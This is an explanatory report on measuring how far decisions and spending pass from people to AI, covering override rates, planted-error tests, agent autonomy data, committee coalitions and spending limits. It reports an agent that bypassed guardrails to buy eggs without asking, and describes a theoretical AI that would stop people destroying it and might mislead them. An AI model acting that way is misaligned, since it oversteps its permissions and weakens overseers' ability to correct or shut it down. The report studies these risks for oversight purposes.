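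### Formal and effective authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The boss picks the project she prefers if she learns enough. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, as long as their interests are close enough that this is better than doing nothing.

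Let E be the chance that the boss is informed and e the chance that the subordinate is. Then:

- the boss effectively decides with probability E;
- the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e.

An AI system can take the subordinate's place. Suppose a benefits officer knows enough to judge 20% of claims independently, and the AI makes a usable recommendation on 90% of all claims. The officer signs every claim but effectively decides only 20% of them. The AI effectively decides 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and neither has a good basis for deciding the other 8%.

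Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase subordinates' effective authority. Both apply to the benefits officer. If the office doubles the officer's caseload, E will probably fall, and authority will pass to the AI without any change in the rules.

The officer can still take a decision back from the AI by looking into the claim. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an extreme case in which people have permanently lost any realistic way to take decisions back, so they keep their formal authority but lose their effective influence. But a low E for small, routine claims may be harmless, because people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action.

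### Levels of automation

Engineers have a finer scale for how people and machines share a decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out ten levels in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), paraphrased here:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
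| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

They also divide the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and not in another. The benefits office might have software that collects and summarises every record but never recommends anything. The software would be at level 1 for choosing an action, but the officer would decide each claim from information the software had selected.

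The levels describe the formal authority set by a system's design. An officer could study a claim for an hour or approve it within a second, and the system would be at level 5 either way. Newer scales for AI agents have a different weakness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several of them, including one adapted from the levels of driving automation, and notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score shows how independently an agent could work, but not how much independence its users allow.

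### Agenda control

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by who got their way in actual decisions. They argued that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up. One of their examples is a professor who plans to raise a grievance at a faculty meeting but stays silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal, so the minutes would not show the conflict.

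AI can also control an agenda in more ordinary ways. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Both approve the outcome, but much of the choosing has happened before they look. Boudreaux told RAND that this kind of influence would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. The recruiter may not know that a strong candidate applied, whereas the silent professor knows there is a grievance.

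The engineers' scale puts a shortlist at level 3, below a single suggestion at level 4. But a recruiter can't pick a candidate the software has removed, while an officer who sees one suggestion alongside all the alternatives can still choose any of them. A monitor that used these levels to attribute decisions would therefore rank the two cases in the wrong order.

### Override rates

The simplest test is to count how often reviewers change or reject what the AI recommends. Organisations often have the data already, since case-management software can log both the recommendation and the final decision.

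The override rate depends on three things:

override rate = q × c + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Two benefits officers who use different software can have the same override rate for opposite reasons:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
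|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong (q) | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (c) | 100% | 10% |
| Right recommendations overridden (f) | 0% | 0% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |

The override rate alone isn't enough to distinguish Officer A, who checks everything and gets good advice, from Officer B, who approves nearly everything and lets through 18 mistakes in every 100 claims.

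A high override rate is more informative, because it at least shows that people are prepared to disagree. Changes over time also help. If overrides halve in a month when nobody has updated the software and the mix of claims is the same, reviewers are probably checking less, whereas a fall after an update may mean the software has improved.

The rate also depends on how much work it takes a reviewer to override the AI. Bader warns that oversight becomes ceremonial if managers have to defend every departure from the AI's recommendation. An officer who must write a page of justification to reject a recommendation, but nothing to accept one, may approve a doubtful claim because the AI recommended it.

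### Review time

A short review time can show that a person didn't read everything they accepted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words of output for each prompt from a user. At 240 words a minute, that takes ten minutes to read. Someone who accepts it after one minute can't have read it all, though a programmer might reasonably run a test instead.

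A long interval proves much less, because it may be mostly waiting. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 code changes written by AI agents and merged into established software projects in May and June 2026. The median time to merge ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor, another coding tool. For 44.3% of the changes, no human other than the author had reviewed the code on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, though a programmer may have checked the agent's work before submitting it.

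Checking whether review time rises with difficulty is more useful. An officer who spends 40 seconds on every claim, whether the file has two pages or sixty, is probably relying mostly on the AI's recommendation.

### Planted errors

Planted errors can show whether reviewers approve an AI's recommendations because the advice is good or because they aren't checking it. The tester mixes some deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones, doesn't tell reviewers which are wrong, and records how many of them the reviewers override. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes this as a way to reveal rubber-stamping. If reviewers approve a planted error, the tester has to withdraw it before it affects anyone.

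If each officer is given 50 planted errors, Officer A should override all 50 and Officer B about five. This directly measures c, the share of errors an officer catches, so the ordinary override rate can then be used to estimate q, the share of the software's real recommendations that are wrong. If f, the share of correct recommendations an officer overrides, is close to zero, q is roughly the override rate divided by c. For Officer B that is 2% / 10%, or about 20%, an error rate the office might not have discovered without the test.

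This estimate is rough. Five catches out of 50 are compatible with a true catch rate of about 4% to 21%, so q could be between 9% and 46%. An office would need several hundred planted errors to get a precise figure, probably by pooling them across officers.

The catch rate, c, also stands in for E in Aghion and Tirole's model, since an officer who spots a wrong recommendation evidently had an independent basis for judging it. When the AI makes a recommendation on every claim, a monitor could set a at 1 − c, which gives the AI no credit for Officer A's claims and 90% of the credit for Officer B's. An officer who rejected one claim in ten at random would also catch 10% of the planted errors, so the tester should check that c is well above f before treating it as a sign of judgement.

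#### What experiments have found

Researchers have run this test on many volunteers, mostly outside their normal work. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult a chatbot, which was sometimes wrong.

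Futurism reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who used the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. In the formula, f was about 7% and c about 20%. Since the two rates differ, the participants did notice some errors, but they noticed few. Across all the experiments, which involved 1,372 people, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

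PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment with 450 people in which half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. With the bonus and feedback, people rejected 42% of faulty advice, up from 20%. Professionals who could lose their licence may therefore do better than the volunteers, although many offices give reviewers no feedback.

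AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which mere access to AI advice nearly eliminated such answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people sought advice less and overrode it more, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. An office could check for this effect by letting reviewers choose "cannot tell" as well as approve or reject. If reviewers almost stop choosing it after the AI is introduced, they may be better informed or merely more confident, and the office could plant errors to find out which.

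Medical professionals are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

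| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the best group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists were not using a real product on real patients, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a hospital. But the gap between the groups suggests that a monitor should report how often people catch wrong suggestions by level of experience, especially if AI is taking over the routine work that junior staff used to learn from.

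*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions while wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved alone. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The paper also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, so a set of planted errors that are all easy to check would make reviewers look more independent than they are.

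#### What planted errors miss

The tester can plant only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. Most tests cover only errors of commission. To cover errors of omission, the benefits office would have to plant suspicious claims that the software passes without comment.

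According to a comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, reviewers may recognise an error but not act on it because they fear liability, or the organisation may respond too slowly to a correct warning. A test that ends when the reviewer flags the claim would count both cases as successful oversight. The test should end only when the office has stopped or changed the decision.

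Reviewers who know that tests are under way may also pay more attention for a while. That is good for claimants, but the catch rate in a test month may therefore not apply to the rest of the year.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the AI

A direct way to measure the AI's influence is to withhold its advice from a random sample of cases and compare the results. If the officers approve 70% of 1,000 claims when they see a recommendation and 60% of another 1,000 when they don't, the advice changed at least one decision in ten.

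A difference of zero doesn't show that the AI had no influence. Advice could turn 100 approvals into refusals and 100 refusals into approvals, leaving the totals unchanged. To find these reversals, officers can record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation and a final one afterwards. This takes more time and may make them think harder than usual, so an office would probably do it only for a sample of cases.

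Two medical trials show that such results can be hard to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and tests in five areas, including diagnosis and treatment plans, found no significant difference. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It is weaker evidence about individual patients, whose diagnoses could have changed without leaving a pattern in the notes.

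*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access seem to have kept control of their diagnoses but missed most of the possible gain in accuracy. So a monitor shouldn't treat low AI influence as good in itself.

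Physicians in that trial had access to a chatbot, whereas the radiologists saw a suggestion for every image. This may explain part of the difference in how much the AI affected them. How an organisation presents advice could matter as much as the quality of the model when working out whether the person or the AI decided.

The comparison also becomes less reliable the longer an organisation has used AI. After five years with the software, the officers might decide badly without it because they are out of practice. The difference between the groups would then be large partly because of lost skill. And if AI chose which claims reached the officers, that choice would affect both groups, so the comparison would not show its influence.

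### Agents that act without approval

These tests work best when a person approves each recommendation, but people who use AI agents often stop doing this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on the company's API. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

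Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Counting only rejected actions would show a loss of human control here, while counting interruptions would show a gain.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder emphasizes instead that they don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and some may turn on auto-approval only because the default setting asks for permission at every step. People also interrupt for reasons other than correction. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

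Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The override problem applies here too, since fewer interventions could mean that Claude improved or that staff paid less attention. The rising success rate favours the first explanation, though Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

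Human involvement is also lower where the work is harder to follow. On the API, 87% of the simplest actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% of actions in highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude, which classified the records, sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. A person may have reviewed some results later, though, outside the records Anthropic could see.

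This doesn't mean that people should approve every step. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* reports an argument by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi that repeated requests for approval may dull users' attention, while long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Anthropic also advises regulators against requiring approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, but the experiments on over-reliance lend it some independent support. Looser supervision is easier to justify for programming, where people can test code before they use it, than for assessing asylum claims, where they would have no such quick check.

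#### Who makes the decisions in a session

In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic tried to attribute each decision directly. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in a session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and credited each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

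This is one of the few large datasets that use decisions as the unit, and separating planning decisions from execution decisions is a clear improvement on a single AI share. If a session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, people make 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions. The overall AI share is 70%, even though people still make most of the choices about what to build.

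The 70% for planning may overstate people's influence. In the earlier study, Claude most often stopped work to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed (35% of stops). A user who picks one makes a planning decision, but only among the options Claude proposed. Even when a transcript shows who picked the option, it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred an approach Claude never mentioned.

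### Maven in the Iran war

In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps identify military targets. Barnes writes in *Computational Vassalage* that US forces struck thousands of targets in the opening hours based on recommendations from Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) gives a lower figure, reporting that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

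One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike on the school (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The first statement concerns formal authority, and it could be true whether or not the people who approved strikes were in a position to reject them.

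The pace of the strikes doesn't settle this either, because several teams could have checked targets at the same time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target. Planners may also have assessed many of the targets before the war.

The published accounts don't establish how many of Maven's recommendations officers rejected, how long they spent on each one, or which possible targets and warnings the system didn't show them. They also don't establish whether officers would have approved the Minab strike without the software. If the cause was an outdated database entry, the failure began with gathering information, and a careful officer with the same file might have made the same mistake. It would be wrong to record the strike either as a decision by AI or as proof that people remained in control.

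### Who can settle a group decision

The tests so far concern one reviewer and one AI system. Moon and Boudreaux built their model for groups that decide together, such as boards, juries and parliaments. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is decisive if it can settle the matter, and a decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would take away that power.

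The model's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their mix of humans and AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux also describe three pathways by which people lose influence: disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part in decisions; AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power of their own; and agenda control.

A committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal winning coalitions, one for each possible set of three members. The table shows what happens to these coalitions under each pathway if we count only votes.

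| Committee | Minimal winning coalitions | Members in each | All human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Disenfranchisement: two people lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI enfranchisement: AI systems replace two people | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agenda control: five people vote on an AI's shortlist | 10 | 3 | 10 |

When people lose seats, the number and size of the coalitions change, but replacing two people with AI systems changes only who is in them. Six of the ten coalitions then consist of two people and one AI system, three consist of one person and both AI systems, and one is still all human. AI systems hold 40% of the seats, but 90% of the minimal winning coalitions include at least one of them.

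The remaining human coalition needs all three people to agree. If the two AI systems always vote the same way, which is plausible if they run on the same model, they decide every question on which the people disagree. A committee whose human members disagree on half of its questions would then leave half of its decisions to AI. The coalition count doesn't include how often the people disagree, so a monitor should get that from the voting record.

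#### Why counting votes misses the shortlist

In the last row of the table, nothing has changed from the original committee. Yet the AI may control the result. Suppose the five members must choose between a school, a clinic and a park for an empty site, and have these preferences:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | School | Clinic | Park |
| Two | Clinic | Park | School |
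| One | Park | School | Clinic |

Suppose five people are voting on whether to choose a school, a clinic or a park. In head-to-head votes, the school beats the clinic by 3 to 2, the clinic beats the park by 4 to 1, and the park beats the school by 3 to 2. An AI system that shortlists two of the three options can therefore determine which one wins, although the minutes would record only the five human votes. The school wins if the AI drops the park, the clinic wins if it drops the school, and the park wins if it drops the clinic.

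Preferences rarely form a cycle like this, but a shortlist can change the decision without one. If all five members would have chosen the school and the AI leaves it off the shortlist, they will choose something else, perhaps unanimously.

The model's concepts can capture this if we treat the AI as part of the decision. An option now needs a place on the AI's shortlist as well as three votes. Each of the ten minimal winning coalitions therefore consists of three people and the AI, and the number of all-human ones falls from ten to zero. If members can add options themselves, three people are enough again and the number returns to ten, though this right is of little use for options they have never heard of.

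An AI that belongs to every winning coalition has a veto, but not complete control. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026), a philosophical paper that uses the same mathematics, explains that such a member is a dictator if one side can win however the group splits in two. When everyone else opposes that member, they can't win without it, so it must be able to win alone. The shortlisting AI doesn't meet this condition, because it can't adopt anything without three votes.

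In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The simplest example is a dictator, who could be a human. Determining whether the end state reflects a loss of human influence to AI therefore also requires knowing who is in the coalition.

To measure a shortlist's influence, the committee could keep the full list of options and restore the excluded ones in a random sample of meetings. If a restored option wins in 12 of 40 such meetings, the shortlist was probably changing about 30% of outcomes. This method misses options the AI never generated. Members can find some of those by writing down their own options before seeing the list, much as Boudreaux lays out ideas before asking a model anything.

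## Measuring control over money, computing power and other resources

Override rates and planted errors are useful only where a person reviews what the AI recommends. If an agent can pay a supplier or rent a server without asking anyone, a monitor can instead measure how much money or computing power the agent can commit. This measure is close to the original worry, because Kulveit and colleagues define disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

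### Ownership, permission and choice

The owner of a resource, the person or system with permission to use it, and whoever chooses its use in practice can all be different:

| Situation | Owner | Has permission to spend | Chooses in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pays the invoice for an order that a manager placed | Company | Agent | Manager |
| An agent picks a supplier and pays it | Company | Agent | Agent |
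| A manager approves the only supplier an agent suggests | Company | Manager | Largely the agent |
| An automated service keeps savings split 60:40 between shares and bonds | Saver | Service | The people who set the split |

No AI system owns anything in these examples, and Davidson's point about owners of capital suggests this could stay true even if AI made every investment decision. Counting what AI systems own would therefore give little warning that control was passing to them.

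Permission is the easiest of the three to measure, because organisations have to enter it into their payment and computer systems. Choice matters more but is harder to establish, so a monitor can start with permission and then check who made the choices.

### Unsupervised spending power

The unit is the value an AI system can commit in a given period without a further human sign-off. Suppose a hotel group spends $1 million a month, and two of its AI agents can make payments by themselves:

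| | Monthly limit | Spent in March |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Advertising agent | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Share of the group's spending | 15% | 6% |

The spending limit is 15%, but the agents spent only 6%. The limit usually changes first, since an agent needs permission before it can spend. However, a manager can double the limit by changing one setting, and the agent may never use the extra money. A monitor should report both figures, because a rising limit with flat spending may only reflect generous default settings.

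A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total an AI system can spend. If the purchasing agent could spend up to $5,000 at a time with no monthly limit, it could keep making $5,000 payments until the account was empty.

Payments that a person approves don't belong in either figure. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking who may authorise what, describes an agent that can pay a $3,800 invoice by itself. Jane, who gave the agent its powers, must approve any payment outside its limits, and a second person must also approve it if it exceeds $25,000. Jane's approval covers only that payment and leaves the agent's limits unchanged.

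Agents can also hand part of their budget to other agents. If the purchasing agent passes $30,000 of its allowance to a second agent that buys linen, the ceiling is still $150,000, provided the software deducts the $30,000 from the first agent's limit. *AESP* (2026) and *Concordat* (2026) both describe software that does this. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so splitting a budget could increase the first agent's allowance. That version also kept running after a dollar budget had run out. The developers have fixed both faults, but a monitor should test whether limits hold as well as read them.

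Limits that exist only as instructions to the agent are weaker still. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed its guardrails and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a journalist without asking first. An agent that must always ask before buying has a nominal limit of zero on what it can spend without approval, but a monitor should use the limit that the bank or payment system enforces.

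Some permissions have to be converted into money. An agent that may run up to ten servers at $4 an hour each can commit $28,800 in a 30-day month. An agent that signs a three-year contract at $2,000 a month has committed $72,000, although only $2,000 leaves the account in the first month. If the hotel group can cancel with three months' notice, the commitment is closer to $6,000.

### Current figures

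#### Payments by AI agents

Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from AI agents, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expects agent payments to remain "very small" relative to the whole business over the next four quarters. In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents accounted for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. If both figures are right, the average agent purchase is worth half as much as the average online purchase. The estimate covers "agent-mediated" purchases, which may include many where a person picked the product and the agent only paid.

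AI probably has more influence over what people buy than over how they pay. Visa's CEO, McInerney, said in September that consumers use AI to shop but aren't yet letting agents control payments (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). If a chatbot recommends a single kettle and someone buys it with an ordinary card payment, the payment data doesn't show that AI influenced the choice.

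Payment networks could produce much better figures. Mastercard advertises that its Agent Pay service recognises and authenticates agents, so it should be able to count their payments. It couldn't count payments by agents that use an ordinary card number without identifying themselves. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether a central body should require agents to have an identity.

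Outsiders can already inspect one payment system in detail. x402 lets software pay for data or computing one request at a time, usually with a digital token that tracks the dollar, and the payments appear on a public ledger. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments on a network called Base over 280 days to June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Ling and colleagues then traced where the money went:

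| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money circulates in a closed loop | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: payer and recipient are in the same linked group of wallets | 64% | 17% |
| Other: the recipient is outside any group the researchers could identify | 15% | 29% |

Three wallets alone made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025. Across the whole period, only $187,861 can be shown to have reached a named service outside the payer's group, and at most $20.3 million could have been genuine. The true value of independent trade could be anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100.

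Headline figures for the same system are much higher. *Hardening x402* (2026) repeats an estimate that x402 was processing payments at a rate of $600 million a year in early 2026. The payments that Ling and colleagues found, including $9.0 million on a second network, come to about $69 million a year before subtracting any fictitious ones. The larger estimate may reflect an unusually busy quarter. Inflating the number of payments is also cheap, because the intermediaries cover the network fees, which were only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

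The ledger also doesn't show who or what controls a payment. A payment from a fixed script that buys a share price quote every minute looks the same as one from an AI model that decided it needed the quote. So even the upper bound of $20.3 million doesn't measure what AI systems chose to buy.

#### Automated investment services

Services that invest people's savings automatically manage much larger sums. Morningstar (2025) put the assets of US digital advice services at between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024. Even the lower figure is over 14,000 times the value of the x402 payments on Base. A monitor shouldn't add the two, because one is a stock of assets and the other is a flow of payments.

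AI seems to control very little of this money in the sense that matters here. The typical service offers portfolios of low-cost index funds at several levels of risk. People design the portfolios, and the software mostly keeps each customer's money in the right one. Some providers also offer active strategies, so a monitor would have to ask them whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI model picks the investments.

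Custodians, the firms that hold investors' assets, have better data because they can see which adviser has authority over each account and what that adviser trades. They would still need advisers to label the trades that an AI model chose.

#### Purchasing by companies

Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first business uses of AI agents to gain commercial traction. These payments mostly complete purchases that somebody has already agreed to. More control passes to AI when an agent chooses the supplier, the quantity or the terms. Kulveit and colleagues include choosing suppliers, investments and hires among the spending decisions that businesses may increasingly give to AI.

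A payment network records the same transfer whether an AI agent chose the supplier or only paid the invoice, but the company's own purchasing software can log who proposed the supplier and who approved it. A monitor should ask companies for the total value of the invoices that agents paid and the value of those for which agents also chose the supplier. If agents paid $900,000 of invoices but chose the suppliers for only $50,000 of them, the second figure is the better estimate of how much spending AI decided.

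#### Computing power

Computing power that AI uses is different from computing power that AI allocates. When a data centre runs a chatbot to answer people's questions, the AI uses computing power at their request. If an agent decides to start 20 copies of itself to search for an answer, it has allocated computing power.

Agents can also use up computing power without anyone having made a sensible choice. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions a student who accidentally used up an entire course's budget of tokens (the units of text by which AI companies usually charge) and a case of AI agents stuck in an endless discussion. Usage limits stop this kind of waste but cause another, because work cut off halfway may be useless.

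Cloud providers hold the best data on how much computing power AI agents allocate, since they bill for each machine and can log which account started it. They could report the amount if customers gave agents separate accounts. Most customers would have a reason to do so anyway, because separate accounts make a runaway agent easier to stop.

### Empowerment as a measure of control

A person can have a large budget and almost no choice about how to use it. Information theory offers a way to measure the choice itself. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a 2005 definition by Klyubin and colleagues, in which empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to their outcomes:

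empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is the resulting state of the world, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much an observer could learn about the action from the outcome. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S) across all the ways the person could choose among the actions.

If each of k actions reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is log2 k bits. A manager who can spend a budget on any of eight uses has log2 8, or 3 bits, of empowerment. If long contracts then leave only two uses, the manager has log2 2, or 1 bit. The manager has lost three quarters of the options, even though the budget is the same size and the manager still signs for it.

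Empowerment also depends on how reliably the software follows the manager's choice. Suppose the finance software ignores that choice half the time and instead picks one of the two remaining uses at random. The manager then gets the chosen use 75% of the time, and empowerment falls to about 0.19 bits.

#### Unlabelled buttons

This measure does not depend on whether people know what their actions will do. Suppose the manager has eight unlabelled buttons, each of which sends the budget to a different use. The capacity is still 3 bits, but the manager can choose the use they want only by luck. A complicated AI system could put people in this position if they kept all their formal options but could not tell what each one would do.

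Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that depends on which goals a person could actually attain:

power = log2 (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

C is the chance that the person would attain a given goal, allowing for mistakes and limited knowledge. The exponent ζ, with a suggested value of 2, gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. With labelled buttons, the sum over eight goals is 8 × 1², which gives 3 bits again. Without labels, the chance of reaching each goal is one in eight, so the sum drops to 8 × (1/8)², or 0.125. The full measure also includes goals that are already met, which keeps it from going below zero.

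#### AI that preserves human power

Heitzig and Potham suggest that AI systems should aim to increase this kind of power, added up over people and time, with extra weight on those who have the least. In their simple theoretical models, such a system would limit how many options it offers people, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. The best number is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right option, which gives about six when β and ζ are both 2.

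The system would also sometimes ask for confirmation before acting. In one example, where people make a mistake 10% of the time, it asks once. It would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. That should worry anyone who wants handovers to AI to stay reversible. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that the system might mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them reach their goals.

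These predictions come from small models and informal reasoning, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach. A monitor couldn't calculate the measure for a real company, because that would require a model of every possible outcome and goal. But it could ask managers how many uses of next year's budget are still open and what each would achieve, then check whether their choices take effect.

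### How well does spending power track influence?

Measuring spending power captures high-stakes decisions far better than counting tasks or hours. If an AI agent signs a ten-year lease, the measure includes all ten years of rent, however little time the signing took. It also captures commitments that are hard to reverse, as long as the monitor counts the full contract and not just the first payment.

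But managers can game this measure by adding a nominal approval step. If someone at the hotel group had to click "approve" for every payment, the ceiling would fall from 15% to zero, even if that person never read anything. Planted errors, such as an invoice for goods that never arrived, would show whether that person checks payments before approving them.

Measuring resources also misses influence that doesn't involve spending. An AI system that drafts a tax law or persuades a minister to cut a programme could redirect billions without controlling any money itself. To cover such cases, a monitor needs to count decisions.

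Spending power can also overstate the loss of control, because a permission that people can withdraw counts as much as one they can't. Denton sees limited, revocable spending power as a promising way to govern agents and suggests registering the wallets they control and capping their spending. Cutting an agent off from payment networks could then work as a kill switch.

Cancelling a card stops only later payments, however, so the speed of the response matters:

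amount at risk = the smaller of (spending limit) and (spending rate × response time)

If the purchasing agent can spend at most $500 an hour and staff would stop it within eight hours, up to $4,000 is at risk. If it can spend $50,000 an hour, the $100,000 limit could be gone in two hours. Spending caps and slower payments may protect people better than approval steps they can't keep up with. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

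### AI's control or the AI company's control?

Suppose a million households each let the same shopping agent spend $200 a month. The unit records $200 million a month under AI control. But if the company that runs the agent can make it favour one supermarket, the company holds much of that control. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on AI concentrating power among a few people, and argue that a great deal of power could also pass to the AI systems themselves. The total for spending power is the same whether people or AI systems hold that power.

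Companies appear to be gaining at least some of this control. In business payments, the most valuable position is shifting towards those who determine what the software may do, according to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Counting agents separately can also hide how few operators run them. In the x402 data, the 112 most active wallets account for half of the payments on Base, but Ling and colleagues found that only three operators account for half once wallets with the same operator are grouped.

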